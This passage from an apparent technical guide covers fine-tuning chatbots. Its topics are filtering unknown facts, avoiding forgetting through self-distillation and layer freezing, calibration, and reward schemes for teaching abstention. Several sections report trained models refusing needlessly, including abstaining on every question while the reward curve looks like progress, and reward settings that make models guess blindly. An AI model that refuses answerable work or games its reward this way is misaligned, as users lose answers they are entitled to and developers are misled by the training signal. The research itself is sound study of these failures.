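UNITcut is the better starting point for most small chatbots. In Becker and colleagues' tests, it removed unsupported claims with almost no loss of supported ones, and the model declined no more often than after ordinary SFT. The model averaged 68.5 on the general tests, 1.3 points lower than after ordinary SFT.

The case for going further and using Recall Rewrite depends on how much harm a false claim does relative to the good a true one does. On biographies, switching from UNITcut to Recall Rewrite removes about 4,100 unsupported claims but loses about 2,500 supported ones, which is worthwhile if a false claim does at least 0.6 times as much harm as a true claim does good. On WildHalu, where the model knows more, the switch removes only about 700 unsupported claims and loses about 1,950 supported ones, so a false claim would have to do nearly three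 times as much harm as a true claim does good. These calculations weight trivial and important claims equally.

For a travel chatbot that answers offline questions about small harbours, Recall Rewrite is probably worth the loss. The subjects are obscure, the traveller can't check a date, and an answer without one is still useful. For a chatbot that mostly drafts emails and explains well-known topics, it would remove many correct details to prevent a few errors, and users would be annoyed when the chatbot refused creative prompts. The choice is harder for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The harm from a wrong dose can easily be more than three times the benefit of a right one, which favours Recall Rewrite, but the refusal to describe Lovenox shows that users would also lose correct answers they need.

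## Fine-tuning without losing facts the model already had

Removing unknown facts from the training answers is meant to stop a chatbot from learning to guess. Leaving them in can also make it give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. For example, a model trained on the opening dates of lighthouses it had never learned about may start to name the wrong country for Milan.

### When the damage appears

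Gekhman and colleagues devised the controlled test that later work builds on. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on 6,142 short questions and answers of 12 types, such as where a place is or whom someone married. They kept the dataset the same size and varied the share of questions classified as Unknown under SliCK. The test questions were about other people and places.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on a separate set of questions usually peaked after 5–10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as it learned the rest. After 50 passes, it could reproduce every training answer.

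A larger share of unknown facts also meant fewer known ones, so Gekhman and colleagues repeated the training with the unknown examples removed. At peak accuracy, removing them made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the models trained without them had hardly declined, while the others had lost accuracy in proportion to their share of unknown facts. Long training did harm mainly when the data contained unknown facts.

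They summarised the results with a fitted line:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3·K − 8.3·U

- K is the number of known examples the model has learned so far, divided by the total number of training examples.
- U is the same for unknown examples.

If 90% of the examples are known and the model has learned the whole training set, the predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 6.6 − 0.8, or about 42.6%. For a half-and-half mixture, it is 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15, or 36.4%. If training on that mixture stops when the model has learned all the known examples but only a tenth of the unknown ones, the learned unknown examples make up 5% of the training set and the prediction rises to 40.1%. These percentages are low partly because a third of the test questions were unknown to the model.

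The line explains 86% of the variation, but it isn't exact. For the half-and-half mixture, measured accuracy was 43.0% at the peak and 38.8% after 50 passes.

### Early stopping and the choice of examples

The easiest remedy is early stopping. The developer saves the model after each pass through the training data, tests each saved version on questions kept out of training, and releases the best one. Gekhman and colleagues warn that this may work less well for a chatbot trained on many tasks, because each task can have a different best stopping point.

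Another remedy is to filter out the unknown examples. Filtering further, to keep only the facts that the model knows best, gave worse results. The table shows accuracy after training on 6,142 examples from a single SliCK category, or on a natural mixture of all four.

| Training examples | All test questions, best point | All test questions, 50 passes | MaybeKnown questions, best point |
|---|---|---|---|
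| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 60.1% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 69.9% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 59.2% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 52.9% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 67.6% |

Training on MaybeKnown facts, which the base model gets right under some prompts but not others, made the model much better at answering other MaybeKnown questions. Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions, which cover the facts the model knew best, was only slightly lower, at 98.4% instead of 98.7%. With early stopping, the natural mixture of facts did just as well, so a developer doesn't need a special dataset, only one that includes some MaybeKnown facts. The worst case was 50 passes on unknown facts alone, which cut accuracy on HighlyKnown questions to 55.8%.

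### Damage in the first few passes

Stopping early does not always prevent the damage. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 44 million parameters on invented biographies. The model first learned which details, such as birthplaces and employers, were common overall. Its performance then stalled while it developed the internal connections that link a question to the right person's name. After that, it began to learn facts about individuals and, at the same time, to give confident wrong answers about people it had never seen.

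When this model was fine-tuned on new people only, its recall of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred updates, before it had learned much about the new ones. By comparison, Stanford's training of Alpaca took about 1,200 updates. Mixing old biographies into the new data reduced the final loss of recall but did not prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on people who had appeared only rarely in the original training caused no such drop, and it raised accuracy on them from 50% to nearly 70%. That fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that half-known facts are useful training examples.

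In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B the birth year, death year, degree subject and university of 2,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it for only three passes on questions of all four types. When every birth-year question in the fine-tuning data was about a person the model had never learned about, its accuracy on birth years it already knew was 25.2%, compared with 54.9% when all the questions were about known people. Accuracy on the other three types fell by about 3 points at most.

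The total number of unknown facts mattered less than whether each type of question had any known examples. When birth-year questions included both known and unknown facts, the losses were small until most were unknown. Without any known ones, even a few unknown birth years did serious damage. A developer who adds the opening dates of 200 obscure lighthouses should therefore also include some opening dates the model already knows.

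The order of the examples matters too. In a worst-case test, Dang and colleagues trained the model on unknown facts first and then on known facts, which made up 20% of the data. The model was almost as accurate as one trained only on known facts, and more accurate than when they shuffled the same examples together.

### Learning new facts while keeping old ones

Kaplan and colleagues looked for a way to teach a model new facts without making it lose facts it already had. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts it had reliably known. Accuracy peaked at 93% within the first two passes through the training data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. It did not fall when they trained on the known facts alone.

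Their main remedy is self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model acts as its own teacher. They first train the model on the known facts for one pass, so that it learns the question format, and save a frozen copy. They then train the model on all the facts, with an added penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ·L_distill(θ; θ₁)

L_distill = average over tokens of τ²·KL(teacher ‖ student)

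- θ stands for the current parameters of the model in training (the student), and θ₁ for those of the frozen copy (the teacher).
- L_task is the usual penalty for giving the training answers a low probability.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's. It is zero when they match.
- λ is the weight of the added penalty, here 1.
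- τ is a temperature that rescales both sets of probabilities before the comparison. At 0.5, the value used here, it exaggerates the gap between likely and unlikely tokens.

Suppose a training example places Bergadena, an invented city, in Greece. The teacher gives Italy a probability of 0.5, Spain 0.3 and Greece 0.2. Ordinary SFT pushes Greece towards 1 and the others towards 0. With λ and τ both set to 1, the combined penalty is lowest when Greece has 0.6, Italy 0.25 and Spain 0.15. The model now answers "Greece", but Italy and Spain keep half their earlier probability.

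Self-distillation cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. On two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, it prevented about 80% of the loss. Using a copy of the model made before any fine-tuning as the teacher slowed learning and gave the worst retention, while a copy made after several passes over the training data had already lost some facts.

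If the model doesn't need to learn new facts, the developer can freeze some of its parameters instead. Each layer of the model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which seems to store many of the facts. The table compares these options with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added parameters.

| Method | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
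|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Ordinary SFT, known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Training the feed-forward parts only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Training the attention parts only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA (best setting) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Training only the attention parts taught the model the question format but almost none of the new facts, and the model kept most of the old ones. With the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training further, to a single type of weight matrix within the attention parts, to get the same protection for the old facts.

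LoRA is not a substitute for these methods. It saved only about 5 points here, and *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that it learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning in a test on mathematical text.

### Why similar names interfere

Kaplan and colleagues considered three possible causes of the loss. Fine-tuning might teach the model to answer whether or not it has the relevant facts, which is Schulman's behaviour-cloning account. New facts might replace old ones because the model has run out of capacity. Or new facts might interfere with old facts about similar things.

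To separate these causes, they taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million facts, the invented names reduced accuracy on real facts by up to 39 points, and the identifiers reduced it by between 0 and 4. With 10,000 facts, the loss grew as the names became more realistic, from 2.1 points for identifiers to 3.8 and 7.2 for partly scrambled names and 10.3 for fully name-like ones.

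They explain this by treating the model's factual memory as a grid of numbers, W. Each subject x has a key k_x, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and each answer y has a similar list, u_y. The score of answer y for subject x is u_yᵀWk_x, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score of answer y for Milan by

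η·⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩·⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and ū is the average of the answers' lists, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The angle brackets measure how closely two lists align. The first bracket sets how strongly the step favours answer y, and the second sets how much of that effect carries over to Milan.

Suppose Milan's score is 5 for Italy and 4 for Greece, and training raises Bergadena's score for Greece by 2. If the keys for Milan and Bergadena overlap by 0.7, Milan's score for Greece rises by 1.4 to 5.4, and the model now places Milan in Greece. If the overlap is only 0.1, as it might be with a random identifier in place of Bergadena, the score rises to 4.2 and the model still places Milan in Italy.

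These pushes partly cancel out when there are many new facts and many different countries. The typical remaining disturbance grows with the square root of the product of the number of new facts and their average squared overlap. Facts whose correct answer has only a narrow lead over the next answer are most at risk. In the main experiment, accuracy on MaybeKnown facts did fall further, from about 64% to 43%.

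The account predicts the direction of these effects better than their size. In the model's last layer, the identifiers had an average similarity of 0.45 to real cities, compared with 0.71 for the invented names. Taken literally, the formula predicts that a million identifiers will do more damage than 10,000 invented names, but the identifiers did less.

The experiment is also weak evidence against a shortage of capacity. Specifying one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so a million of these facts need about 8 million bits. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can store 3 billion bits. Even if the model were already full, adding these facts would displace well under 1% of its knowledge.

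Marek and colleagues found that spare capacity can matter in very small models trained for very long. Their 6-million-parameter model, trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, could not improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, even with a penalty against forgetting. A model trained on only 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without that loss. Ai2's 2.7-billion-parameter base model, trained on about 1,950 tokens per parameter, lies between the two.

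### Hidden or erased

A model that stops giving the right answer may still have it stored. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, fine-tuned a model only on new facts and saw its recall of some old facts collapse, partly recover and then slowly decline. The model never saw the old facts during this training, so they must have survived the collapse.

Their explanation also uses keys, which all share a component of strength α. Early in training, the internal representations of the old facts all move together, at a rate of roughly −α times the average error gradient from the new facts. If the new places are all in Greece or Spain, this shift favours those two countries for every place and masks Milan's answer. Once the model has learned the individual new places, the shift interferes with correct answers, so further training undoes it and Milan's answer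 partly returns. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact build up and cause the lasting decline.

When the new answers are spread over all the possibilities, the common shift mostly cancels out and only the slow decline remains. This is probably closer to what Kaplan and colleagues observed, since they balanced the invented places across countries. They also found that known entities had moved relative to one another inside the model, not just together. Longer training may not bring lost facts back.

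The studies disagree about which part of the model changes. Dang and colleagues found that learning unknown facts weakened the model's attention to the name in the question, and that limiting changes in attention reduced the damage. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention stayed stable, and they reproduced the collapse in a simple network that has no attention. The freezing results support Zucchet and colleagues' explanation, because training only the feed-forward parts did as much damage as training the whole model.

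### The test on Alpaca's data

Alpaca's examples are less tidy than lists of places and countries, so Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 of them. To measure forgetting, they turned facts mentioned in the data into questions and held 229 questions out of training, all of which the base model reliably answered correctly. To measure instruction following, they had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model compare the answers to 200 instructions with reference answers. The preferred rate counts each win as one and each tie as half.

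| Model | Preferred rate after four passes | Factual accuracy after five passes |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no fine-tuning | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention parts only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Both remedies kept more facts than ordinary SFT, and self-distillation did so with no sign of worse instruction following. However, the differences are small. The gap in factual accuracy between ordinary SFT and self-distillation is 13 questions, and the base model's preferred rate varied between 37.8% and 39.8% across repeated tests.

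Early stopping would have done about as well on facts. Under ordinary SFT, accuracy rose to 86.9% after three passes, the highest point in any of the runs, and dropped to 80.3% after the fourth. But the preferred rate was best after four passes. Gekhman and colleagues had warned about this conflict between stopping points. Stanford also trained Alpaca for three passes, but with more data and a different base model, so these results don't show that Alpaca's training stopped at the best time.

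The test makes it more plausible that Alpaca lost the name of Tanzania's capital during fine-tuning, especially if LLaMA had learned it only weakly, but this is still a guess.

### Losing facts and learning to guess

Kaplan and colleagues argue that the results with identifiers are hard to reconcile with a purely behavioural account, because the model saw just as many unknown facts in both cases but lost real ones only when the names were similar. This is a good argument about why models lose known facts, but it provides little evidence about whether they learn to guess. A model that has learned to guess can still say that Milan is in Italy, because it knows the answer. It may also have learned to guess only about strings that look like "Loc_fcfb46ee".

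The evidence for guessing comes from other experiments, such as Kang and colleagues' on the "blind guess" and Becker and colleagues' on biographies, which tested models on facts they did not know. Both accounts can therefore be true. After training on unfamiliar lighthouse dates, a chatbot might invent a date for another obscure lighthouse and also get the date of a famous one wrong.

Gekhman and colleagues found that training on unknown facts lowered accuracy by up to 14 points on the types of question in the training data, and by up to 6 points on seven types that were not. For example, training on "Where is this place located?" could harm answers to "Who founded this company?" They took this as a sign that the model had learned a habit of answering without knowledge, though interference could also explain it. Dang and colleagues found that such damage spreads through shared wording. Unknown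 facts lowered accuracy by 16.6 points on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7 points on questions with the same meaning but different wording. A habit tied to certain phrasings would produce this pattern, but so would interference between similar inputs.

Self-distillation addresses the loss of known facts, but there is no clear reason to expect it to stop the model from guessing. The teacher has learned from examples that always give an answer, so staying close to the teacher won't teach the model to say "I don't know".

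### Setting up a training run

Before training, the developer should set aside a few hundred facts that the base model knows, including some that it gets right only under some prompts, since it tends to forget those first. With 229 questions, a drop of two or three points could be chance, so a larger set is better. Testing both these facts and instruction following after every pass over the training data shows when to stop, which may be after only one or two passes.

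If the chatbot only needs to learn how to answer, the developer can filter out unknown facts and use ordinary SFT with early stopping. *Recall Rewrite* and UNITcut do this filtering for long answers. *MixSD* (2026) suggests a warning sign that takes less computation, the average penalty the base model gives the training answers before fine-tuning, on the hypothesis that improbable answers cause more forgetting. An answer can also be improbable because of its style, so a high penalty is a reason to check it, not to delete it automatically. Training only the attention parts is a reasonable alternative for a model with 1 or 2 billion parameters, but the developer should test this first on a larger model.

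If the chatbot must learn new facts, such as a harbour authority's list of opening dates, self-distillation is the better choice. It runs the frozen copy of the original model at every training step, so the developer needs enough memory for a second model. The developer should mix known dates in with the new ones and put some of the known dates at the end of the training data.

A related method also protects facts that don't resemble the training data. Marek and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B Instruct generate text from only the start-of-document marker, then penalised changes in its predictions on that text while they trained it to write code for hardware design. This almost eliminated the drop in its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. Those tests were multiple-choice, so a developer who uses the method still needs to check whether the chatbot can produce a date without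 being given answers to choose from.

A lower learning rate also reduces forgetting, but the model then needs more updates to learn the same material. In Marek and colleagues' tests, further reductions helped less and less, so beyond a certain point, lowering the rate takes more computing without preserving more facts.

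## Training the model to admit that it does not know

Even a chatbot trained only on answers it already knew will get questions it can't answer. If a traveller asks about a lighthouse the model never learned about, a good reply is "I don't know", perhaps with a suggestion to ask at the harbour office. Base models contain some of the information needed to recognise when this reply is right. Ordinary tuning makes that information less reliable and does not teach the model to act on it.

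### Why tuned models sound sure

Researchers often measure overconfidence with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

- N is the number of answers, and |B_m| is the number in bin m.
- acc(B_m) is the share of answers in the bin that are right.
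- conf(B_m) is the model's average confidence in those answers.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions. It has 90% confidence in 60 answers, of which 42 (70%) are right, and 50% confidence in the other 40, of which 20 (50%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 points and zero, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0, or 12 points.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six base models with their makers' tuned versions on the multiple-choice test MMLU. It reports that tuning raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 71.8% but roughly tripled average calibration error (ECE), from 6.2% to 19.3%. Adding the chat template, as a real chatbot does, raised ECE by another 2.7 percentage points and accuracy by another 1.1.

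In all three model families, tuning raised ECE more in the smaller model than in the larger one. For example, ECE rose from 6% to 38% in Gemma 3 4B and from 10% to 22% in Gemma 3 27B. Developers usually tune with preference training as well as SFT, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase SFT alone causes.

The tuned models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared in the conversation as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn, then asked the model how likely it was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, depending on how they asked. A developer can therefore reduce calibration error (ECE) without any training by pasting the chatbot's answer into a user message before asking for a confidence estimate. This lowered ECE by 10 to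 26 points on average.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with their tuned versions on three multiple-choice tests. After tuning, ECE based on the models' probabilities was higher in all nine cases. The confidence that the models stated as a number also rose every time, but this sometimes brought it closer to their actual accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B got 82.2% of a set of school science questions right both before and after tuning, while its average stated confidence rose from 49% to 90% and the ECE of that stated confidence fell from 33% to 8.5%.

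Stated confidence became better calibrated in six of the nine cases and worse in three. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it got worse, but they asked for the model's confidence in all four options for each question, including the wrong ones. A model that rates everything as 90% likely does badly on that test.

### The decision to answer

A model may fail to abstain because it has no internal signal that the question is unanswerable, or because it has one and answers anyway. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues investigated this in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), using ten tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their unanswerable questions included questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a needed document removed.

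Before a model writes anything, it has a score for every token that could come first. Nguyen and colleagues separated the tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Insufficient evidence", from all the others. They then defined the commit-abstain margin for a prompt x:

Δ(x) = highest score of any answer token − highest score of any abstention token

Suppose a visitor asks who designed the town's second lighthouse, which doesn't exist. If "The" scores 14 and "Insufficient" scores 11, the margin is +3 and the model starts to answer. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the models did next.

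The margin helps distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, it was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time. But it was positive for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. The models also leaned towards abstaining on 32% of the questions they should have answered.

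The margin is approximately the sum of contributions from the model's feed-forward parts and its attention heads, the units that make up each attention part. To find which of these components matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each one a gate that could multiply its output by a number between 0 and 1, and left the model's own parameters unchanged.

1. They adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
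2. From there, they continued with a pressure to close every gate. Components whose gates stayed open anyway count as promoting an answer.
3. Starting again from the end of step 1, they applied a pressure to open every gate. Components whose gates stayed closed count as promoting abstention.

The components found to promote either answering or abstaining made up a median of 5.2% of the total. Those promoting an answer tended to sit in earlier layers, so the abstaining components acted later and often failed to reverse the model's tendency to answer. Amplifying the abstaining components cut answers to unanswerable questions by about a third but raised needless abstention from 32% to 41.5%.

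Adding a small classifier avoided that trade-off. Before the model writes its first word, the classifier uses the contributions of these components to predict whether the question is answerable. It made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points more often than using the sign of the margin, and cut needless abstention to 12.7%. A simple logistic regression on the same numbers gained 10.6 points.

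This is good evidence that models often fail to use information they have. It is less informative about the lighthouse's opening date, which exists but was never learned by the model, because Nguyen and colleagues didn't study wrong answers to answerable questions.

### Relabelling unknown questions

The most direct way to teach abstention is to put it in the training answers. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) first has the untuned model answer every training question once. The developer then compares its answers with the correct ones to divide the questions into certain and uncertain. In the main version, every training example keeps its correct answer, followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure". A variant replaces the answers to the uncertain questions with an expression of doubt.

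The variant is probably safer because the main version still trains the model to produce answers it didn't know, which could teach it to guess and add a caveat. A single attempt is also a cruder test of knowledge than SliCK's repeated questioning.

Zhang and colleagues tested models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. LLaMA 7B, the base of Alpaca, refused to answer 96.6% of a set of questions with false premises after R-Tuning, compared with 18.4% after ordinary tuning. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 87.3% and 2.1%. None of these questions were answerable, so the figures don't measure how often the models refused needlessly.

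The gains on answerable questions were less consistent. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model's confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. On factual questions from the same subject areas as the training data, LLaMA 7B scored 93.6 with R-Tuning and 93.3 with ordinary tuning. On other subjects, it scored worse with R-Tuning (74.6) than with ordinary tuning (78.1).

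### Using the model's own probabilities

R-Tuning needs a correct answer for every training question. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, replaced those answers with a measure of the model's confidence, the average log-probability of the tokens in its own reply:

s(q) = (1/m) · Σ log P(t_i | q, earlier tokens)

Here q is the question, and t_1 to t_m are the tokens of the reply. If a reply has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, s is (−0.11 − 2.30)/2, or about −1.2. If both tokens had a probability of 0.9, s would be −0.11.

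They ranked the training questions by s and changed the target for the lowest-scoring ones to "I'm not sure." For the rest, the target was the model's own reply, right or wrong. They then fine-tuned each model with LoRA and tested it on 700 short factual questions about people and things that were not in the training data. The table compares this label-free version with a labelled version, which used correct answers to decide where to abstain. They set the label-free version to answer roughly as many questions as the labelled one.

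| Model | Wrong share of answers, untuned | Wrong share, with labels | Wrong share, without labels | Questions answered, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

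Asaria and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference between the two versions on any model. The labels seem to add little because, on a new question, both versions can rely only on the model's internal signs of uncertainty.

The tuned models answer few questions, which is a serious drawback. Out of 100 questions, the tuned Llama 3.2 1B answers 19 and gets about 12 right and 7 wrong. If the untuned model answers all 100, it gets about 29 right and 71 wrong. Tuning removes about 64 wrong answers but also loses about 17 right ones. Qwen3 4B would go from about 34 right answers to 7. A developer can choose a looser threshold, but the model then gives more wrong answers.

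Those errors include confident ones, which this signal can't catch. Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all test items were answered wrongly but too confidently to be flagged. That figure must come from a looser threshold than the table's, where wrong answers made up at most about 7% of all items. As with Recall Rewrite, any mistake the model makes confidently stays in the training answers.

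### When guessing pays

Reinforcement learning takes another approach. The model writes its own answers, and a program or another model scores them. If a right answer earns R, an abstention A and a wrong answer W, a guess with probability p of being right earns p·R + (1 − p)·W on average. Guessing pays when that exceeds A, which means when

p > (A − W) / (R − W)

| Right / abstain / wrong | Guessing pays when the chance of being right is above |
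|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / −1 | 0% |
| +2 / −3 / −3 | 0% |
| +1 / −0.5 / −1 | 25% |
| +1 / 0 / −1 | 50% |
| +2 / 0 / −3 | 60% |
| +1 / +0.5 / −1 | 75% |
| +1 / 0 / −3 | 75% |

A model with a 1% chance of naming the right year should therefore guess under either of the first two rewards and abstain under all the others. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with +2/−3/−3 and with +2/0/−3. As test questions became less familiar, the +2/−3/−3 model guessed at random more often, while the +2/0/−3 model abstained more often.

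*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scores a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If abstentions were scored as wrong, all the responses in a group with no right answers would score the same, and training would favour none of them. Scoring abstention at 0 makes training favour it over wrong answers in such a group, while a right answer still scores highest in any group that has one.

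The models were trained on one benchmark of factual questions and tested on it and three others. The table gives the average results without supplied documents. The version of R-Tuning used here had the model answer each training question 256 times and relabelled the question "I don't know" only if every answer was wrong.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B: right / wrong / abstained | Llama 3.1 8B: right / wrong / abstained |
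|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 23% / 61% / 16% | 32% / 53% / 15% |
| Ordinary SFT | 21% / 79% / 0% | 25% / 75% / 0% |
| R-Tuning | 10% / 11% / 79% | 20% / 34% / 47% |
| Reward +1/−1/−1 | 29% / 71% / 1% | 37% / 63% / 0% |
| Reward +1/0/−1 | 19% / 13% / 69% | 31% / 21% / 49% |

The Llama results are the best evidence for using rewards. The model abstained about as often after training with the +1/0/−1 reward as after R-Tuning, but with the reward it gave far more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The reward-trained model must therefore have abstained more often on questions it would have got wrong.

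When Wei and colleagues tested 3-billion-parameter models with supplied documents, the method also reduced wrong answers, from 45% to 22% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 45% to 16% for Qwen2.5 3B. Llama's accuracy barely changed, going from 47% to 49%, while Qwen's fell from 45% to 38%.

Changing the reward for abstaining had roughly the effect that the formula predicts. When given supporting documents, the 8-billion-parameter Llama abstained on 15% of questions with a reward of −0.5, 24% with a reward of zero and 34% with a reward of +0.5. Across the same three settings, wrong answers fell from 27% to 19% to 16%, and right answers from 58% to 57% to 51%. Raising the reward from −0.5 to zero lost almost no right answers, but raising it further to +0.5 lost six right answers for every four wrong ones it prevented.

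A fixed reward also sets the threshold in advance. Some developers train a separate model for each penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) offers finer control over the target without a separate decision system.

### How a model learns to refuse everything

The formula gives the best policy, but training may not find it. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* how a penalty for errors can teach a model to abstain on everything. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time, and scores 1 for a right answer, −4.5 for a wrong one and zero for abstaining. If it always answers, its average score is 0.3 − 0.7 × 4.5, or −2.85. Training can raise that average quickly by making the model abstain more on every question, including the ones it can answer.

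Once the model rarely answers, it rarely produces a right answer that training can reward. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but Che and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the penalty's pull back towards that model fades at the same rate as the reward signal. Meanwhile, the average reward climbs from −2.85 towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. In their test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering within ten training updates, even on questions it could still solve.

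The usual way of scaling rewards within a group, subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation, can also change the threshold for answering. Suppose seven of eight replies abstain and one answers. The answer then scores +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 4.5. When answers are rare, the model therefore learns to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, although a penalty of 4.5 should set the threshold at 82%.

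Their proofs use simplified models, and collapse isn't inevitable. Wei and colleagues' Qwen model started with more wrong answers than right ones and still answered about a third of the questions after training. But when the team checked answers with simple rules instead of a language model, their Llama model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. Rules can reject a correct answer because of its wording, which makes answering look worse than it is.

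A developer can check for this risk before training by comparing the model's average accuracy with the guessing threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems with a reward for right answers and a smaller one for "I don't know". Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered. When the reward for "I don't know" was less than 70.1% of the reward for a right answer, the model still answered more than 20% of problems at the end of every run. If a small model were asked only about obscure lighthouses, its accuracy would be well below most useful thresholds, so the training set should also include plenty of questions it can answer.

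Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model always answers and reports a confidence c, for which it receives a reward of 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On average, this reward is highest when c equals the chance that the answer is right. A separate reward encourages right answers. The released chatbot replaces any answer below a chosen confidence with "I don't know", and the developer can change the cut-off without retraining.

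Other refinements use the group of sampled answers to judge how hard a question is. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds 1 − 2p̂ to the score of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers in the group that were right. Abstaining therefore gains 0.67 when one of six attempts is right and loses 0.67 when five are. On Llama 3.1 8B, this improved abstention over the plain +1/0/−1 reward on 17 of 31 test sets, with almost the same accuracy (72.6% against 72.7%). This is weak evidence of an improvement, because each method had only one training run.

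*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rewards abstention only when none of 16 sampled answers is right, and penalises it otherwise. It also trains the model to judge its own reasoning before answering. On a school maths test, Qwen2.5 7B trained this way answered 94% of the questions and got 91% of those right, compared with 93% and 87% when trained with the +1/0/−1 reward.

This rule works better for maths than for dates. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing a date correctly, it has about a 56% chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 tries, and the rule would then penalise it for abstaining.

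### New kinds of question

Abstention learned on one kind of question may not carry over to another. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites an earlier finding that it is hard to make abstention work across subjects through instruction tuning. Nguyen and colleagues' classifier also transferred only partly, as its average gain over the sign of the margin fell to 6.9 points on two test sets it was not trained on.

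Wei and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which an R-Tuning model trained on factual questions abstained on 91.3% of school maths problems and solved 2.4%. The original model had solved 83%. Ordinary SFT on the same questions also cut the score, to 16.3%, so the training had probably damaged the model's ability to work through a problem as well as making it abstain more often. The model trained with the +1/0/−1 reward abstained on 2.7% of the problems and solved 84.6%.

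Relabelling doesn't always cause this. Huang and colleagues trained R-Tuning models that abstained on only 10% to 18% of problems from the same maths test. The choice of training questions and the form of the answers may matter as much as the method.

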